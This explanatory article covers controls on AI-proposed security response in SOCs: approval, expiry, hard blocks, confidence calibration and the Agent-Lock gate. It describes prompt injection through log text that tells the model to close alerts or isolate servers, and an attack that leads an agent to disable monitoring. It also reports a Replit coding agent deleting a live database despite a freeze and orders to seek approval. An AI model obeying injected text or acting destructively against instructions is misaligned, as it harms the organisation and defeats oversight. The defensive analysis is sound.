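# Human confirmation, dry runs, break-glass access and hard blocks for AI-proposed security response

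## How AI came to propose response actions in security operations

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and tools that watch an organisation's computer systems for attacks and respond to them. Responding means changing those systems, for example by cutting a computer off the network, disabling an account or restoring a server. For a long time, a person decided on each response action or wrote a rule for it in advance. Products on sale in 2026 also let an AI system investigate an alert and propose an action, and some let the AI execute it too.

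A mistaken response action can halt a business, just as an attack can. Organisations therefore use gates, which are checks outside the AI model that a proposal must pass before anything happens. Human confirmation requires an authorised person to approve the specific action. A dry run reports what the action would do without doing it. Temporary privilege, including emergency "break-glass" access, gives someone permissions they do not normally have for a short time. A hard block forbids an action even if someone approves it during an incident.

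### From event to response

Computers record what happens on them, such as a login, a program starting, or a file being copied to another machine. Each record is an event. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 security operations center (SOC) practitioners about language models, including a security chief who spoke of millions of log entries a day. Detection software compares events with rules and a baseline of normal activity, and raises an alert when something looks suspicious. An analyst then investigates whether the alert is genuine and how far the intruder got. Response comes last, and many alerts never lead to one because they are false alarms.

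Security operations centres usually divide their work into tiers, and *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes four. Tier 1 analysts, often juniors, sort the incoming alerts. Tier 2 handles the serious ones, Tier 3 handles major incidents and hunts for intruders that no alert caught, and Tier 4 manages the centre. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), a survey of 444 practitioners for the training organisation SANS, notes that many organisations hand off-hours monitoring to an outside company, whose analysts may know the network only through remote monitoring.

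Security operations centers (SOCs) rely mostly on three kinds of software. A SIEM (security information and event management) platform gathers logs from across the network and correlates them. EDR (endpoint detection and response) software is installed on each laptop and server, monitors what runs there, and can act on the machine directly. A SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platform connects to the other tools and carries out prepared sequences of actions, known as playbooks. Alerts from endpoint software trigger a response in 86% of the SOCs in Crowley's survey, automated SIEM alerts in 78%, and reports from ordinary users in 77%.

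None of these tools has complete data. The government guidance *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) gives the example of an organisation that collects logs from ten of its twelve directory servers, the machines that check logins. The SIEM, and any AI that depends on it, cannot detect what happens on the other two.

### What each response action does

Containment is the part of response that stops an attack from spreading, and most of the common actions serve it.

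| Response action | Effect on the machine or person | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a device | The machine loses the network. Its user cannot reach shared files; if it is a server, everyone who relies on it loses the service | An analyst releases it |
| Contain a device | Traffic to and from a suspicious machine stops at the other machines | An analyst releases it |
| Block traffic | Firewalls refuse an address or a type of connection, legitimate uses included | Remove the rule |
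| Disable an account | The person cannot log in, and programs that log in with the account fail | Re-enable the account |
| Revoke credentials | Passwords, keys or open sessions stop working | Issue new ones |
| Quarantine a file or stop a process | The program stops; stopping a process also wipes its memory, evidence included | Restore the file or restart the program; the memory is gone |
| Restrict applications | Only programs from an approved publisher run | Lift the restriction |
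| Restore a server | A backup replaces the present state, and later work disappears | Only from another saved copy |

Isolation is the action that comes up most often in what follows. According to Microsoft's *Explain device actions*, an isolated machine loses its network access but stays connected to the Defender service, so analysts can still monitor it and release it remotely. On newer versions of Windows, analysts can leave e-mail and chat working. Isolation has no timer and, as the vendor Attic Security points out, lasts until somebody reverses it, so a machine that the SOC isolates by mistake and forgets about stays cut off.

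### From playbooks to agents

Administrators have long written small scripts for obvious cases, such as blocking an address after repeated failed logins. SOAR platforms extended this practice with playbooks, which combine steps across several tools and specify every possible action before an incident starts. For example, if the EDR reports ransomware on a workstation with high confidence, a playbook might isolate the workstation, disable its user's account and open a ticket.

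Fixed rules can also cause mistakes. The agency guidance *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* warns that a badly configured SOAR can mistake ordinary behaviour for an attack, isolate it, and disrupt services. This is wrongful containment (containment of a system or account that no attacker had touched), and it can happen without a language model. The guidance says SOAR is usually unsuitable for organisations without an experienced security team and a working SIEM.

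Microsoft's automatic attack disruption was a middle step. Packt's *Microsoft Defender XDR’s automatic attack disruption* dates the feature to 2022. It uses AI models to recognise an attack in progress with high confidence, then acts without waiting for a person. The models' output determines when it acts, but Microsoft chose the short set of actions it can take. Microsoft lists containing a device and suspending an account among them, and has since added isolation.

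Language-model agents loosen that second part. A large language model produces text in reply to text, and Habibzadeh and colleagues describe an agent as such a model with external tools attached. In a SOC, an agent works roughly as follows. An alert identifies a machine and an account. The model writes a query for the SIEM, ordinary software runs it and adds the results to the model's input, and the model writes another query. After some rounds, the model produces a verdict and names an action and a target. Software then turns that line into a command to the EDR or to the directory of accounts. Because the model only produces text, the natural place for a gate is the point where software turns that text into a command.

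Vendors sell AI-proposed response as a fix for brittle playbooks. According to Help Net Security's *SentinelOne expands security operations automation with governed AI*, which carries a vendor announcement from August 2026, playbooks are decision trees that break when events depart from the script, while SentinelOne's Purple AI chooses the next step based on what its investigation found. Customers prepare and validate reusable response blocks, one of which the model calls, and decide beforehand where the AI may act alone and where it must stop for sign-off. SentinelOne reports more than 8,500 critical investigations a day. Microsoft's *The Agentic SOC*, a 2026 white paper, reports that the company's own agents investigate 75% of incoming incidents. Both figures come from vendors and count investigations, not the machines that an AI isolated.

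The drawback of this flexibility is that part of the review has to happen during the incident. A reviewer can read a playbook in advance and object to a specific step, but an agent's action on a particular machine isn't known until the agent proposes it.

### How many SOCs let AI act

In Crowley's survey, 79% of respondents use AI or machine learning, but only 36% use it as a defined part of SOC operations. The other 43% use it informally. The survey question does not separate language models from older statistical detection, and it does not cover what the AI is allowed to change.

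In *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), 39% of 536 respondents named automated incident response among their uses of AI. Among those using AI in their security work, 7% described the deployment as fully autonomous, with very little oversight. These shares are probably higher than in the industry as a whole, because every respondent's organisation was already adopting AI or planning to. The survey is only somewhat more independent than the vendors' own surveys, since it had commercial sponsors and Bromiley works for a vendor of AI security tools.

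In the survey, 37% of respondents said they trusted AI to make decisions without human interaction in incident response, but only 30% said the same about confirming that a threat is real. This is odd because incident response depends on that confirmation.

Vendors have asked about approval more directly. In a survey by Darktrace, which sells AI security software, 14% of respondents let AI take some remediation actions independently, 70% let it act with human approval, and 13% let it only recommend actions. Torq (2026), which sells SOC automation, found that 92% of its respondents were confident in AI for containment and 37% used it for that. Only 3% wanted human approval on everything. This may be consistent with Darktrace's 70%, because Torq asked about preferences and "everything" includes harmless steps such as looking up an address.

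These surveys suggest that roughly one SOC in ten allows unattended execution. Approval before execution appears much more common, but only vendor data supports that comparison. Neither SANS survey distinguishes between an AI that proposes an isolation and one that carries it out.

### How a proposal goes wrong

The model sometimes misreads the evidence. It may treat two machines with similar names as one, or report a connection that isn't in the logs, which is usually called hallucination. In Bromiley's survey, about two-thirds of respondents said AI guidance had led them in the wrong direction at least once in the past year, and 9% said this had happened more than twenty times. These figures rely on memory, and the question covered every kind of AI guidance. Analysts can at least check for misreadings by looking at the original records.

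A model can also interpret every record correctly and still make a wrong proposal because the records lack the deciding fact. A SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues about a model that kept flagging the nightly backups, because large encrypted transfers at night look just like data theft and the model had no information identifying them as scheduled jobs. About half of the practitioners traced unreliable output to this kind of missing context, and some blamed their own SOCs for failing to supply it. In the backup case, giving the model a list of scheduled jobs would help much more than using a better model.

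Hostile text is the third source of error, and the only deliberate one. Attackers choose some of the text that ends up in logs, such as file names, e-mail subjects and the usernames entered in failed logins. A language model receives this text in the same stream as its instructions and may follow commands in it, a weakness known as prompt injection. A username written as an order to close the alert could hide an intrusion, and one written as an order to isolate a server could make the defenders' own tool disrupt their systems. Thurner and colleagues left such attacks off their prepared list of risks, but participants repeatedly raised them. This is evidence that a small, mostly Western European group worried about these attacks, but not much evidence of how often they succeed.

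The same errors cause missed attacks as well as wrongful containment. Practitioners in the study expected their main concern to shift towards missed attacks as they delegate more. Gates on response actions don't prevent a missed attack when the AI has already dismissed the alert.

### Approval, supervision and audit

"Human oversight" can mean approval before an action, supervision with the power to interrupt it, or audit afterwards. The simplest way to tell these apart is by what happens when nobody responds, for example at night. If an action needs approval, it does not happen until someone gives it, so the server keeps running and any attacker on it can continue. Under supervision, the action goes ahead unless someone stops it during a set delay or while it is under way. Stopping it is realistic for a script resetting four thousand passwords, but much less so for a single isolation that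 finishes almost at once. An auditor reviews the action after it is complete, and can release the machine and tighten the rules for next time but cannot undo the downtime.

Product descriptions blur the distinctions between approval, supervision and audit. SentinelOne promises that customers can trace, audit and override every AI action. That alone amounts to supervision or audit, and actions require approval only where the customer sets a stop. Microsoft's white paper lists isolating an account among the actions that need human approval, but elsewhere lists isolating a compromised device as a task for agents to perform autonomously. The difference may be defensible, since the need for approval should depend on [what an action affects and how easily it can be reversed](#).

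 Approval has a weak point of its own, in that a tired approver may simply agree with the machine.

### A payroll server at 02:00

In a hypothetical case, a manufacturing company's SOC receives an alert at 02:00. The payroll server, which calculates and pays everyone's wages, is sending a large volume of encrypted data to an address outside the company. The transfer runs under a service account, a login used by a program rather than a person. The AI investigates for a few minutes and proposes isolating the payroll server and disabling the service account.

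The AI may be right, in which case every minute of delay leaks more salary and bank details. It may instead have flagged a new backup job that nobody recorded, and isolating the server would then stop the pay run due at 06:00. Disabling the account could do wider damage, because programs on other machines may log in with it. One analyst in Thurner and colleagues' study thought an accidental lockout "not a big deal", since an administrator can unlock the account the next day. That is reasonable for one employee's account, but this account would need to be unlocked sooner.

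Three other machines share the network, and isolating each would have different consequences. Isolating an employee's laptop inconveniences one person. The domain controller checks logins for the whole company, which makes it a tier-0 asset, a system the rest depend on. Isolating it could lock out everybody, including the responders. According to trackr.live's *Defender’s Auto-Isolate Preview*, which quotes Microsoft's documentation, the preview version of Microsoft's automatic isolation works only on end-user workstations, and critical assets get a narrower treatment that blocks particular ports and directions of traffic. Automatic isolation would therefore apply to the laptop but not to the payroll server or the domain controller.

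The last machine is a plant controller, a computer that runs physical equipment on the factory floor and is part of operational technology (OT). Disconnecting it could leave a pump or furnace running with no operator able to adjust it from the control room. The SOC may not monitor it. In Crowley's survey, only 16% of respondents said their SOC covers all its at-risk industrial, building and other connected devices, and another 29% said it covers some.

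## Deciding which actions need a person

Organisations have to decide before an incident which AI-proposed actions need a person's approval. Requiring approval for every action would give up much of the speed the SOC bought the AI for, but requiring none could let the AI shut down payroll after misreading a log. Sasha Slankamenac, an architect at the technology company Dariel, told IT-Online that an AI should have less authority over actions that are harder to reverse or affect more of the organisation, and that some actions should be off-limits to it.

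Whether an action needs a person's approval depends mainly on its reversibility and blast radius, how critical its target is, and how good the evidence is. Each criterion is harder to apply in awkward cases than it first seems.

### Reversibility

An action is reversible if somebody can undo it before it causes lasting harm, so an undo button alone doesn't make an action reversible. Suppose the SOC isolates the payroll server at 02:10 and releases it at 09:00, after somebody confirms that the suspicious transfer was a backup. Releasing the server fully restores its network connection, but the 06:00 pay run never happened, and some employees may be unable to pay their rent on time. The same mistake might harm nobody on a day without a pay run.

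Attempts to reverse an action can also fail. Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device* warns that machines behind a web proxy may not recover from isolation. Once isolated, machines that send all their traffic through a VPN lose contact with the Defender service, which analysts normally use to release them. Analysts can release an unresponsive Windows machine with a script, but each script works on only one device and expires after three days. Only a Global Administrator, one of the most powerful roles in a Microsoft environment, can lift the restrictions that automatic attack disruption places on a user, and whoever holds that role may be unavailable at night.

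Isolation can take effect late, because Defender keeps trying for up to three days if the target is offline. A laptop shut on Friday evening could lose network access on Monday morning, when the reason for isolating it may no longer hold.

Teams can sometimes choose a more reversible version of an action, such as disabling a firewall rule instead of deleting it. According to Microsoft, isolations carried out by automatic attack disruption have a time limit, unlike manual ones. A forgotten laptop would therefore be reconnected eventually, but the pay run would be saved only if the isolation ended before 06:00.

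### Blast radius

Blast radius is the set of systems, users and processes that an action would affect, and it can be much larger than the target named in the proposal. Many companies run several virtual machines on one physical server. If that server runs Microsoft's Hyper-V software, isolating it also disconnects every virtual machine on it, according to Microsoft, even though the proposal would list only one target. Containing a router can likewise cut off everyone behind it. Microsoft Defender displays a warning before containing a router and leaves the choice to the analyst, but the warning helps only if whoever submits the action reads it.

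The service account in the payroll case is even harder, because companies don't always keep a list of which programs log in with each service account.

Small actions also add up. A reviewer who considers laptops one at a time may approve isolating two hundred of them, which amounts to an outage. Microsoft recommends containing no more than 100 devices at once, though to protect the performance of other machines rather than to limit disruption to staff.

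### Criticality of the target

A machine's importance doesn't settle whether an action on it needs a person, because a wrong action and a delay both do more harm on a critical machine. The decision requires [a comparison of the two](#). If an attacker controls a domain controller, for example, isolating it may lock out the whole company, but waiting leaves the attacker in charge of everybody's logins. Microsoft also points out that activity that is routine on an ordinary server can be a sign of compromise on a tier-0 system.

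Microsoft's solution is to change the action to a narrower form of blocking that leaves a compromised domain controller running. This requires the software to identify what each machine is for. Microsoft started with domain controllers and planned to extend coverage to other valuable systems, such as the servers that synchronise a company's own directory with the cloud.

A payroll server may not appear on any such list, and it is critical for only a few hours each month. The people who know this are in finance, not security. Slankamenac wants business leaders to name the processes that nobody may interrupt, and to accept that perhaps one or two percent of automatic actions elsewhere will be wrong and need reversing. A SOC with fifty automatic isolations a week would then isolate a machine by mistake every week or two, which a company could probably tolerate for laptops.

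### Quality of the evidence

Good evidence comes from records that an attacker could not easily have written, and it rules out innocent explanations. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of five common AI agent designs on the same 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from a simulated attack. Every design dismissed at least 40% of the attack alerts. One design dismissed 99% of them when its searches returned no records, compared with 30% when at least one search returned something. The agents were treating an empty result as a sign of innocence, although they might only have searched in the wrong place.

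The AI can also make the same mistake in the other direction and treat legitimate activity as an attack. In the payroll case, it might search for a scheduled backup, find none and conclude that the transfer is theft. But the search would also find nothing if the backup was never recorded. Further queries may not help, whereas a person can phone whoever runs the payroll system.

### Why the model's confidence is not enough

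An agent can attach a confidence score to its proposal, such as 0.95, but the model generates this number in the same way as the rest of its text, and nothing makes it match how often the model is right. A score above 0.9 is therefore not enough reason to let an action run without approval.

Tsegai and colleagues describe a model that classified seven successful e-mail logins by one employee, all from the same internal address within three minutes, as an attack, with a confidence of 0.95. The logins were harmless, and a mail program reconnecting to its server would leave the same records. A rule that isolated machines at a confidence of 0.9 would have cut the employee off. In the researchers' system, a second model challenges each verdict without seeing the first model's reasoning, and a third weighs the evidence instead of applying a threshold to the confidence figure. The system overturned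 this verdict.

The second model's rating of the strength of its own challenge was more useful. It was at least 0.8 in all 31 cases where the third model overturned a verdict, and all 31 reversals were correct. But the third model could see the rating, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the rating is useful. The system's 19 remaining errors had all drawn challenges rated 0.2 or less, so a threshold on this rating would have missed them all.

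Broader tests also found overconfidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions and found an average confidence of 88% against an accuracy of 79%. The gap grew with difficulty. On the hardest version of a task about predicting lifespans, the models' stated chance of being right was 34%, when the true chance was about 10%. On easy questions they were often underconfident. Most of these models date from 2024 and 2025, and the ones built for reasoning did much better on the lifespan task.

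Agents that carry out long tasks may be worse at judging their own work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 programming tasks, then asked the same models how likely each finished solution was to work.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
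| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Programming isn't security response, but both involve many steps and a result that can look plausible while being wrong.

Engineers can correct inaccurate confidence scores. If proposals marked 0.9 turn out right half the time, software can display 0.5 instead. Kaddour and colleagues found that such a correction almost removed the average error for GPT-5.2-Codex but did not show which solutions would fail. Given one working solution and one broken one, the model rated the working one higher only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) is more favourable, treating agents' confidence as useful for ranking cases, though not as a probability. Training may also help. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), rewarding small models for accurate confidence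 gave a usable early warning of which tasks they would fail. The clearest results came from two text-based simulated environments, so it is too early to rely on this method in a SOC.

Microsoft says automatic containment requires a confidence of 99% or higher, meaning the detector has been right at least 99% of the time on real production data. New detectors first run in an audit mode. The figure comes from a vendor describing its own product, but a measured track record is a much better criterion than a model's self-reported confidence.

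Even a perfectly accurate probability leaves out the consequences of a decision. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) criticizes detection scores because they usually don't reflect those consequences. A 95% chance of an attack is probably enough to isolate a laptop, but not a domain controller. A SOC can use confidence to decide which proposals to look at first, but high confidence shouldn't exempt an action from approval.

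### How Agent-Lock sorts actions

*Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* (Addington, February 2026) presents a gate called Agent-Lock that applies most of these criteria in software. It sits between the AI agent and the tools that carry out actions, and it treats the agent as an untrusted operator.

Before the model reads a log, Agent-Lock removes or neutralises text that looks like an instruction and tags each field with its source. The model then investigates and fills in a typed action schema, a form with fixed fields for the type of action, the target, the justification, the risk level, the evidence and a rollback plan. In Addington's example, the agent proposes isolating one machine because it contacted an attacker's server, cites the log entry from the endpoint software, and names the command that would release the machine. Because each piece of evidence has its own entry, ordinary software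 can check where it came from. The form also includes a confidence figure, but none of the published rules use it.

Next, a rule engine compares the form with several registries. The asset registry, drawn from the company's machine inventory, lists each machine's owner and its tier, from 0 (most critical) to 3. The change-control registry lists approved changes, who approved them and when they apply. In the payroll case, it could explain the transfer if somebody had filed a ticket for the new backup job. Other registries cover user accounts, business hours, network dependencies and how far to trust each source of evidence.

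The trust scores change with experience. After each incident, Agent-Lock updates the score of every source that the agent relied on:

new score = (1 − η) × old score + η × outcome

The outcome is 1 if the evidence held up and 0 if it did not, and η sets how fast the score changes. With η at 0.1, a source with a score of 0.90 falls to 0.81 after one failure. Evidence from a low-scoring source cannot justify a disruptive action. This rule is meant to stop an attacker from steering the agent through text in a web request.

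The engine returns one of three verdicts. "Allow" executes the action. "Escalate" pages a person to approve it. "Block" returns an error to the agent without paging anyone. The engine contains no language model, so the same form and registries always produce the same verdict.

Disruption budgets, which Addington calls autonomy budgets, keep disruptive actions from adding up by limiting how many the agent may take in a time window. He gives no figures, but a company might let the agent isolate five laptops an hour and send the sixth isolation to a person. He describes the budgets in one place as quotas for each asset or identity, and in another as limits on the blast radius across assets and identities. A SOC would need a limit across assets and identities, because a quota for each machine would still let the agent isolate two hundred laptops once each.

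Under the other rule, Agent-Lock pages a person if the agent takes more than three medium-risk actions within 60 seconds. An agent that acts every 21 seconds would never trigger this rule, so the budgets have to catch slower sequences. In Addington's own example, an attacker gets the agent to stop a monitoring program and then change the access rules. Two actions are too few to trigger the rule, though a separate rule against disconnecting monitoring or login systems might catch them. The agent also fills in the risk level on the form, so if the count relied on that field, an agent could avoid escalation by marking its actions as low-risk.

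### What Agent-Lock guarantees

Addington states as a formal property that if an attacker has manipulated at most one log record in a decision, no action that Agent-Lock executes can disrupt a tier-0 asset. This property depends on a rule that always blocks four types of action on tier-0 assets: isolating a host, shutting it down, revoking a user and changing access rules.

The proof makes three assumptions:

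- The registry labels every tier-0 asset correctly, and Agent-Lock treats an unknown machine as tier 0.
- The tools do exactly what the approved action describes, without other side effects.
- The attacker can manipulate only one log record per decision and cannot alter Agent-Lock or the asset registry.

The rule depends on the type of action and the label of the target, never on the logs. Hostile text in the logs may therefore change what the model proposes, but it cannot change the rule's result for a given action. This holds for any number of forged logs, as long as the registry stays correct.

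Safety therefore depends entirely on the labels rather than the model. If the inventory lists a domain controller as a tier-2 file server, the rule does not apply, and Agent-Lock may allow the isolation. Labels also go out of date. The prototype copies the inventory every hour and caches each result for up to another hour, so a machine that becomes critical at 01:00 might not be protected until nearly 03:00.

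Treating unknown machines as tier 0 avoids some outages, but if an intruder plugs in their own laptop, Agent-Lock will block the agent from isolating it because the laptop isn't in the inventory. Analysts can still isolate it with their own tools if they notice it.

The assumption about side effects is fragile too. Suppose a domain controller runs as a virtual machine on a Hyper-V server labeled tier 2. If the agent proposes isolating the server, the target is not tier 0, but the isolation still cuts off the domain controller's network access. Agent-Lock's map of network dependencies could prevent this, but somebody has to keep the map accurate. The paper's sample code also covers fewer actions than the property does, because it blocks only shutdowns and isolations of tier-0 machines and leaves out revoking users and changing access rules.

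### What the test found

Addington tested Agent-Lock on 50 synthetic incidents, running each one five times. He took network traffic from a public dataset of attacks on connected devices and embedded it in made-up SOC records. Twenty incidents were real threats, fifteen were unusual but harmless, ten contained hostile instructions, and five tried to trick the agent into attacking the company's own systems. He counted a violation when the agent carried out a destructive or incorrect action in one of the last three groups.

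| Measure | GPT-4 without a guard | Form check only | Agent-Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct action on real threats | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Violations, harmless incidents | 14% | 10% | 0% |
| Violations, hostile or misleading incidents | 22% | 18% | 0% |
| Valid actions refused | Not applicable | Not applicable | 6% |

Checking only the form of a proposal achieved little, because a harmful proposal can fill in every field correctly. When Addington switched off the check on evidence sources, eight of the ten hostile instructions succeeded, compared with none when it was on. However, Agent-Lock also refused 6% of valid actions and added an average of 54 milliseconds per decision, a negligible delay compared with the seconds a language model takes.

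These results are encouraging but limited. Zero violations in fifteen distinct incidents is compatible with a true rate of up to about 18%, and repeating the same incidents five times adds little. The reported percentages are also puzzling, because fifteen incidents run five times make 75 runs, and no whole number of violations out of 75 rounds to 14%, 10%, 22% or 18%. All four would fit a count out of 50, the size of the full set. If Addington divided by 50, the unguarded agent's failure rate on the hostile and misleading incidents was far higher than 22%.

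The test covered only the checks on a single proposal. It did not measure log cleaning, the disruption budgets, the burst rule or the protection of monitoring and login systems. Addington lists long sequences of actions and outdated inventories as future tests. He does not report how often Agent-Lock paged a person, so a SOC can't use the results to estimate how many approvals to expect.

### The Security Autonomy Matrix

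The Security Autonomy Matrix is a written policy in the form of a table, in which security leaders record what they allow AI agents to do. Each row covers one workflow, such as isolating computers or removing phishing e-mails. It lists how independently the AI may act, who is accountable for its actions, where a person steps in, what harm could still occur, what would prompt a review of the decision, and when the entry expires.

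The matrix sets autonomy separately for five classes of action:

| Class | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Read | Looking at data |
| Write | Changes that the AI can undo in the same system |
| Send | Messages to people outside the team |
| Spend | Committing money or other resources |
| Delete | Changes that somebody can reverse only from a saved copy or by rebuilding, if at all |

Isolating a computer or disabling an account counts as a write. Stopping a process counts as a delete, because its memory is lost. Each class of action gets a level from 0, where a person does everything, to 4, where the AI acts alone and a person audits it later. At level 2 a person approves each action, and at level 3 the AI acts alone within set limits.

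A sample row for isolation, with invented values, starts at level 2. An analyst approves each isolation, and the incident response lead must approve isolating any server or more than five workstations. After an accurate quarter, the company may let the AI isolate up to five workstations per incident without approval when a detection is strong. If two isolations in a quarter are false, the company requires approval again. If the row expires before the responsible person renews it, everything above level 2 drops to level 2. A new version of the model is also a reason to review the row.

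One quarter without mistakes is weak evidence that the AI is reliable. If its decisions to isolate machines are wrong 5% of the time on average, it still has about a 36% chance of making no mistakes in a quarter with twenty isolations. A company with few incidents should probably wait longer before it stops requiring human confirmation.

The classes also don't capture some harm, because they depend on whether the AI can restore the system. Isolating the payroll server counts as a write even when the real damage is a missed pay run. The row's approval rules have to account for that harm, which is why the sample treats servers differently from workstations.

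Somebody has to turn each row of the matrix into permissions and approval settings before it can stop an agent. Agent-Lock can stop an agent, but its rules don't require a named owner, and only emergency rules have an expiry date. A SOC could use both, with the matrix recording who decided what and a gate like Agent-Lock enforcing those decisions.

### The four machines

The table applies both methods to a proposal to isolate each machine in the running example.

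| Target | Agent-Lock | Sample row of the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's laptop | Allowed if the evidence is trusted and the budget has room | An analyst approves; later, the AI may act alone |
| Payroll server | Depends on the company's own rules | The incident response lead approves |
| Domain controller | Blocked without asking anyone | The incident response lead approves |
| Plant controller | Blocked if the inventory lists it as tier 0 or omits it | Depends on whether it counts as a server or a workstation |

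The laptop is the easy case, and the methods mostly disagree about how soon to trust the AI with it.

The company still has work to do on the payroll server, which is important but not tier 0. Neither of the two sample rules in Addington's paper would stop the server from being isolated. The company could add a rule that requires a person to approve any isolation of the server in the hours before a pay run. It would need another rule for the service account, because the tier-0 rule checks its target against the register of machines, not the register of accounts. Under the matrix, disabling the account is a write, so a person approves it at level 2. That person still needs to know which programs use the account.

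The methods differ on whether a person can approve isolating the domain controller. Agent-Lock gives the agent no way to request approval, even when the attack is real. It might also reject Microsoft's narrower option of blocking particular ports, because its list of disruptive actions includes changing access rules. The sample row lets the incident response lead approve full isolation, which is more flexible but relies on one person's judgement at 02:00. A company that considers this too risky can set the level to 0 for domain controllers and leave the whole task to people.

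The plant controller is the most dangerous to get wrong. Many such controllers are managed from ordinary Windows computers, and an inventory could easily list one of those computers as a tier-3 workstation. Agent-Lock might then allow the AI to isolate the computer, and the sample row might eventually let it do so without asking. Sending the proposal to an analyst might not help, because the analyst may not know what the computer controls. The company needs a separate rule for plant equipment, either [a prohibition](#) or a requirement for approval from someone who runs the plant.

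## Human confirmation: what an approval must contain

When a rule sends a proposal to a person, the software needs to know exactly what that person agreed to before it executes anything. A click on an "Approve" button isn't enough. A valid approval has five parts:

- the exact action, with its target and parameters
- the evidence that the approver saw
- an authorised approver who did not make the proposal
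- an expiry time
- a record of the decision and its outcome

*From recommendation to remediation in 4 stages*, a guide from the search and security software vendor Elastic, has a very similar list. However, Elastic asks only for a record of who approved and doesn't require the approver to be different from the proposer.

The table applies the five parts to the payroll server, with invented details.

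| Part | Payroll example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Action, target, parameters | Isolate the payroll server and release it at 05:00 | The approval also covers disabling the service account |
| Evidence | Size, destination and start time of the transfer; no backup job found | The approver can only trust the AI's conclusion |
| Approver | The incident response lead | Whoever made the mistake also approves it |
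| Expiry | 02:40 | Someone approves at 08:00, when the facts have changed |
| Record | Who approved what and when, and whether the transfer stopped | Nobody can tell later who cut off payroll or whether it helped |

### What the approver agrees to

The AI in the payroll case proposed isolating the server and disabling the service account. An analyst may want only the first, and can't choose it if the screen has a single button for containing the threat. The parameters of each action also matter, such as when isolation ends. Manual isolation in Microsoft Defender has no timer, so the company would need its own software to release the server at 05:00. Elastic suggests that a proposal is too vague if reviewers have to type in a machine name or other details.

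The command that runs must also match the one the person approved. If a language model rewrites the command after approval, the target may change. The software should therefore save the proposal, show its fields to the approver and execute the saved copy. Any change to the fields should cancel the approval. Approvers need to see the fields, not just the model's summary, because hostile text in a log could lead the model to describe a disruptive action as harmless.

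AWS's guidance on AI agents, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, describes a standing approval, in which a person approves a pattern once and future actions that match it run without further approval. AWS advises companies to limit each standing approval to a specific command, set of parameters or resource, and to be able to revoke it. A standing approval to block one list of known malicious addresses would fit this advice, but permission to block any address would not, because people would no longer approve any address blocks.

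The approver also needs evidence that could change the decision. Elastic's sample request gives the number of matching log entries and refers to the AI's analysis in a separate case file, so a reviewer who doesn't open the file sees only the number. AWS recommends saving the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences before notifying anyone, then highlighting the few facts that matter most. For the payroll server, these would include the original network records and a note that the AI searched for a scheduled backup without finding one. Even good evidence doesn't guarantee a good decision, since a tired approver may not read it.

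### Who approves, and for how long

Permission to isolate machines doesn't give someone authority over every machine. A night analyst may be able to isolate the payroll server but not know when the pay run starts. The company can therefore name approvers for each group of machines. AWS suggests one reviewer for low-risk changes and stricter approval for riskier ones, such as several reviewers or confirmation through a separate channel.

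The approver should also be independent of the proposal. If an analyst asks the AI to isolate a machine and then confirms the AI's proposal, the confirmation only tests whether the AI understood the request, and nobody has checked the analyst's judgement.

Approvals expire because the evidence behind them goes out of date. By 08:00, the intruder may have moved to another machine, or somebody may have identified the transfer as a backup. Elastic's example allows 30 minutes for the whole workflow, including the AI's investigation, so a slow investigation leaves the reviewer less time.

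The expiry has to cover execution as well as the decision. Defender keeps retrying an isolation while a machine is offline, so a command that an analyst approves within the 30 minutes could still cut off a laptop days later unless the software cancels it.

A useful record shows who decided, what they saw, what ran and whether it worked. Microsoft keeps a similar record when an employee asks to run a program with extra privilege, including the approver's account, both people's reasons and when the approval expires. Elastic's sample code gets two of these details wrong. An optional message inserts the reviewer's free-text notes after "Approved by" instead of a name. The follow-up check runs immediately after the action and covers the previous five minutes, so it can count errors from before the fix. Neither flaw matters much in a demonstration, but a company that copied the code could end up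 with a misleading record.

### How software pauses for an answer

Elastic pauses for human approval immediately before the first step that increases the impact. In its example, a workflow collects log entries about a failing online shop, has an AI agent analyse them, and saves the analysis to a case file. It then asks a person whether to clear a cache on one machine. If the person approves, the workflow runs a simulated version of the action, followed by a check. If not, it only records the decision. Pausing before the investigation would delay harmless searches, and pausing after the action would be too late for the person to prevent it.

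AWS offers several ways to pause, which differ in who answers and what happens next.

With **user confirmation**, the agent stops before calling a particular function and sends the function's name and parameters to the company's application. The application shows them to the user, who answers yes or no.

With **return of control**, the agent passes the function call to the application, which can then ask a person to confirm it, run its own checks, change the parameters or reject the call. Developers turn this on for a whole group of actions. The application shouldn't change the parameters after a person has approved them, because it would then execute a call that nobody approved.

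AWS recommends both methods mainly when the person using the application is also the approver. For a separate reviewer, it suggests a **workflow callback**. The workflow pauses and issues a token. An approval application shows the reviewer the request, then returns the token with the decision. Only the approval application has the credentials to resume the workflow, so reviewers don't need them.

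The payroll case would suit a callback, because the AI starts the investigation on its own and the incident response lead may be at home. User confirmation would be enough for an analyst who is already working with the AI on a laptop alert.

### Why an instruction to the model is not a gate

A company could instead write "ask before changing anything" in the model's prompt. In July 2025, the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit when it deleted a live database. The database held information on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent not to proceed without human approval. He had also told it to show all proposed changes before making them, according to SFist (2025).

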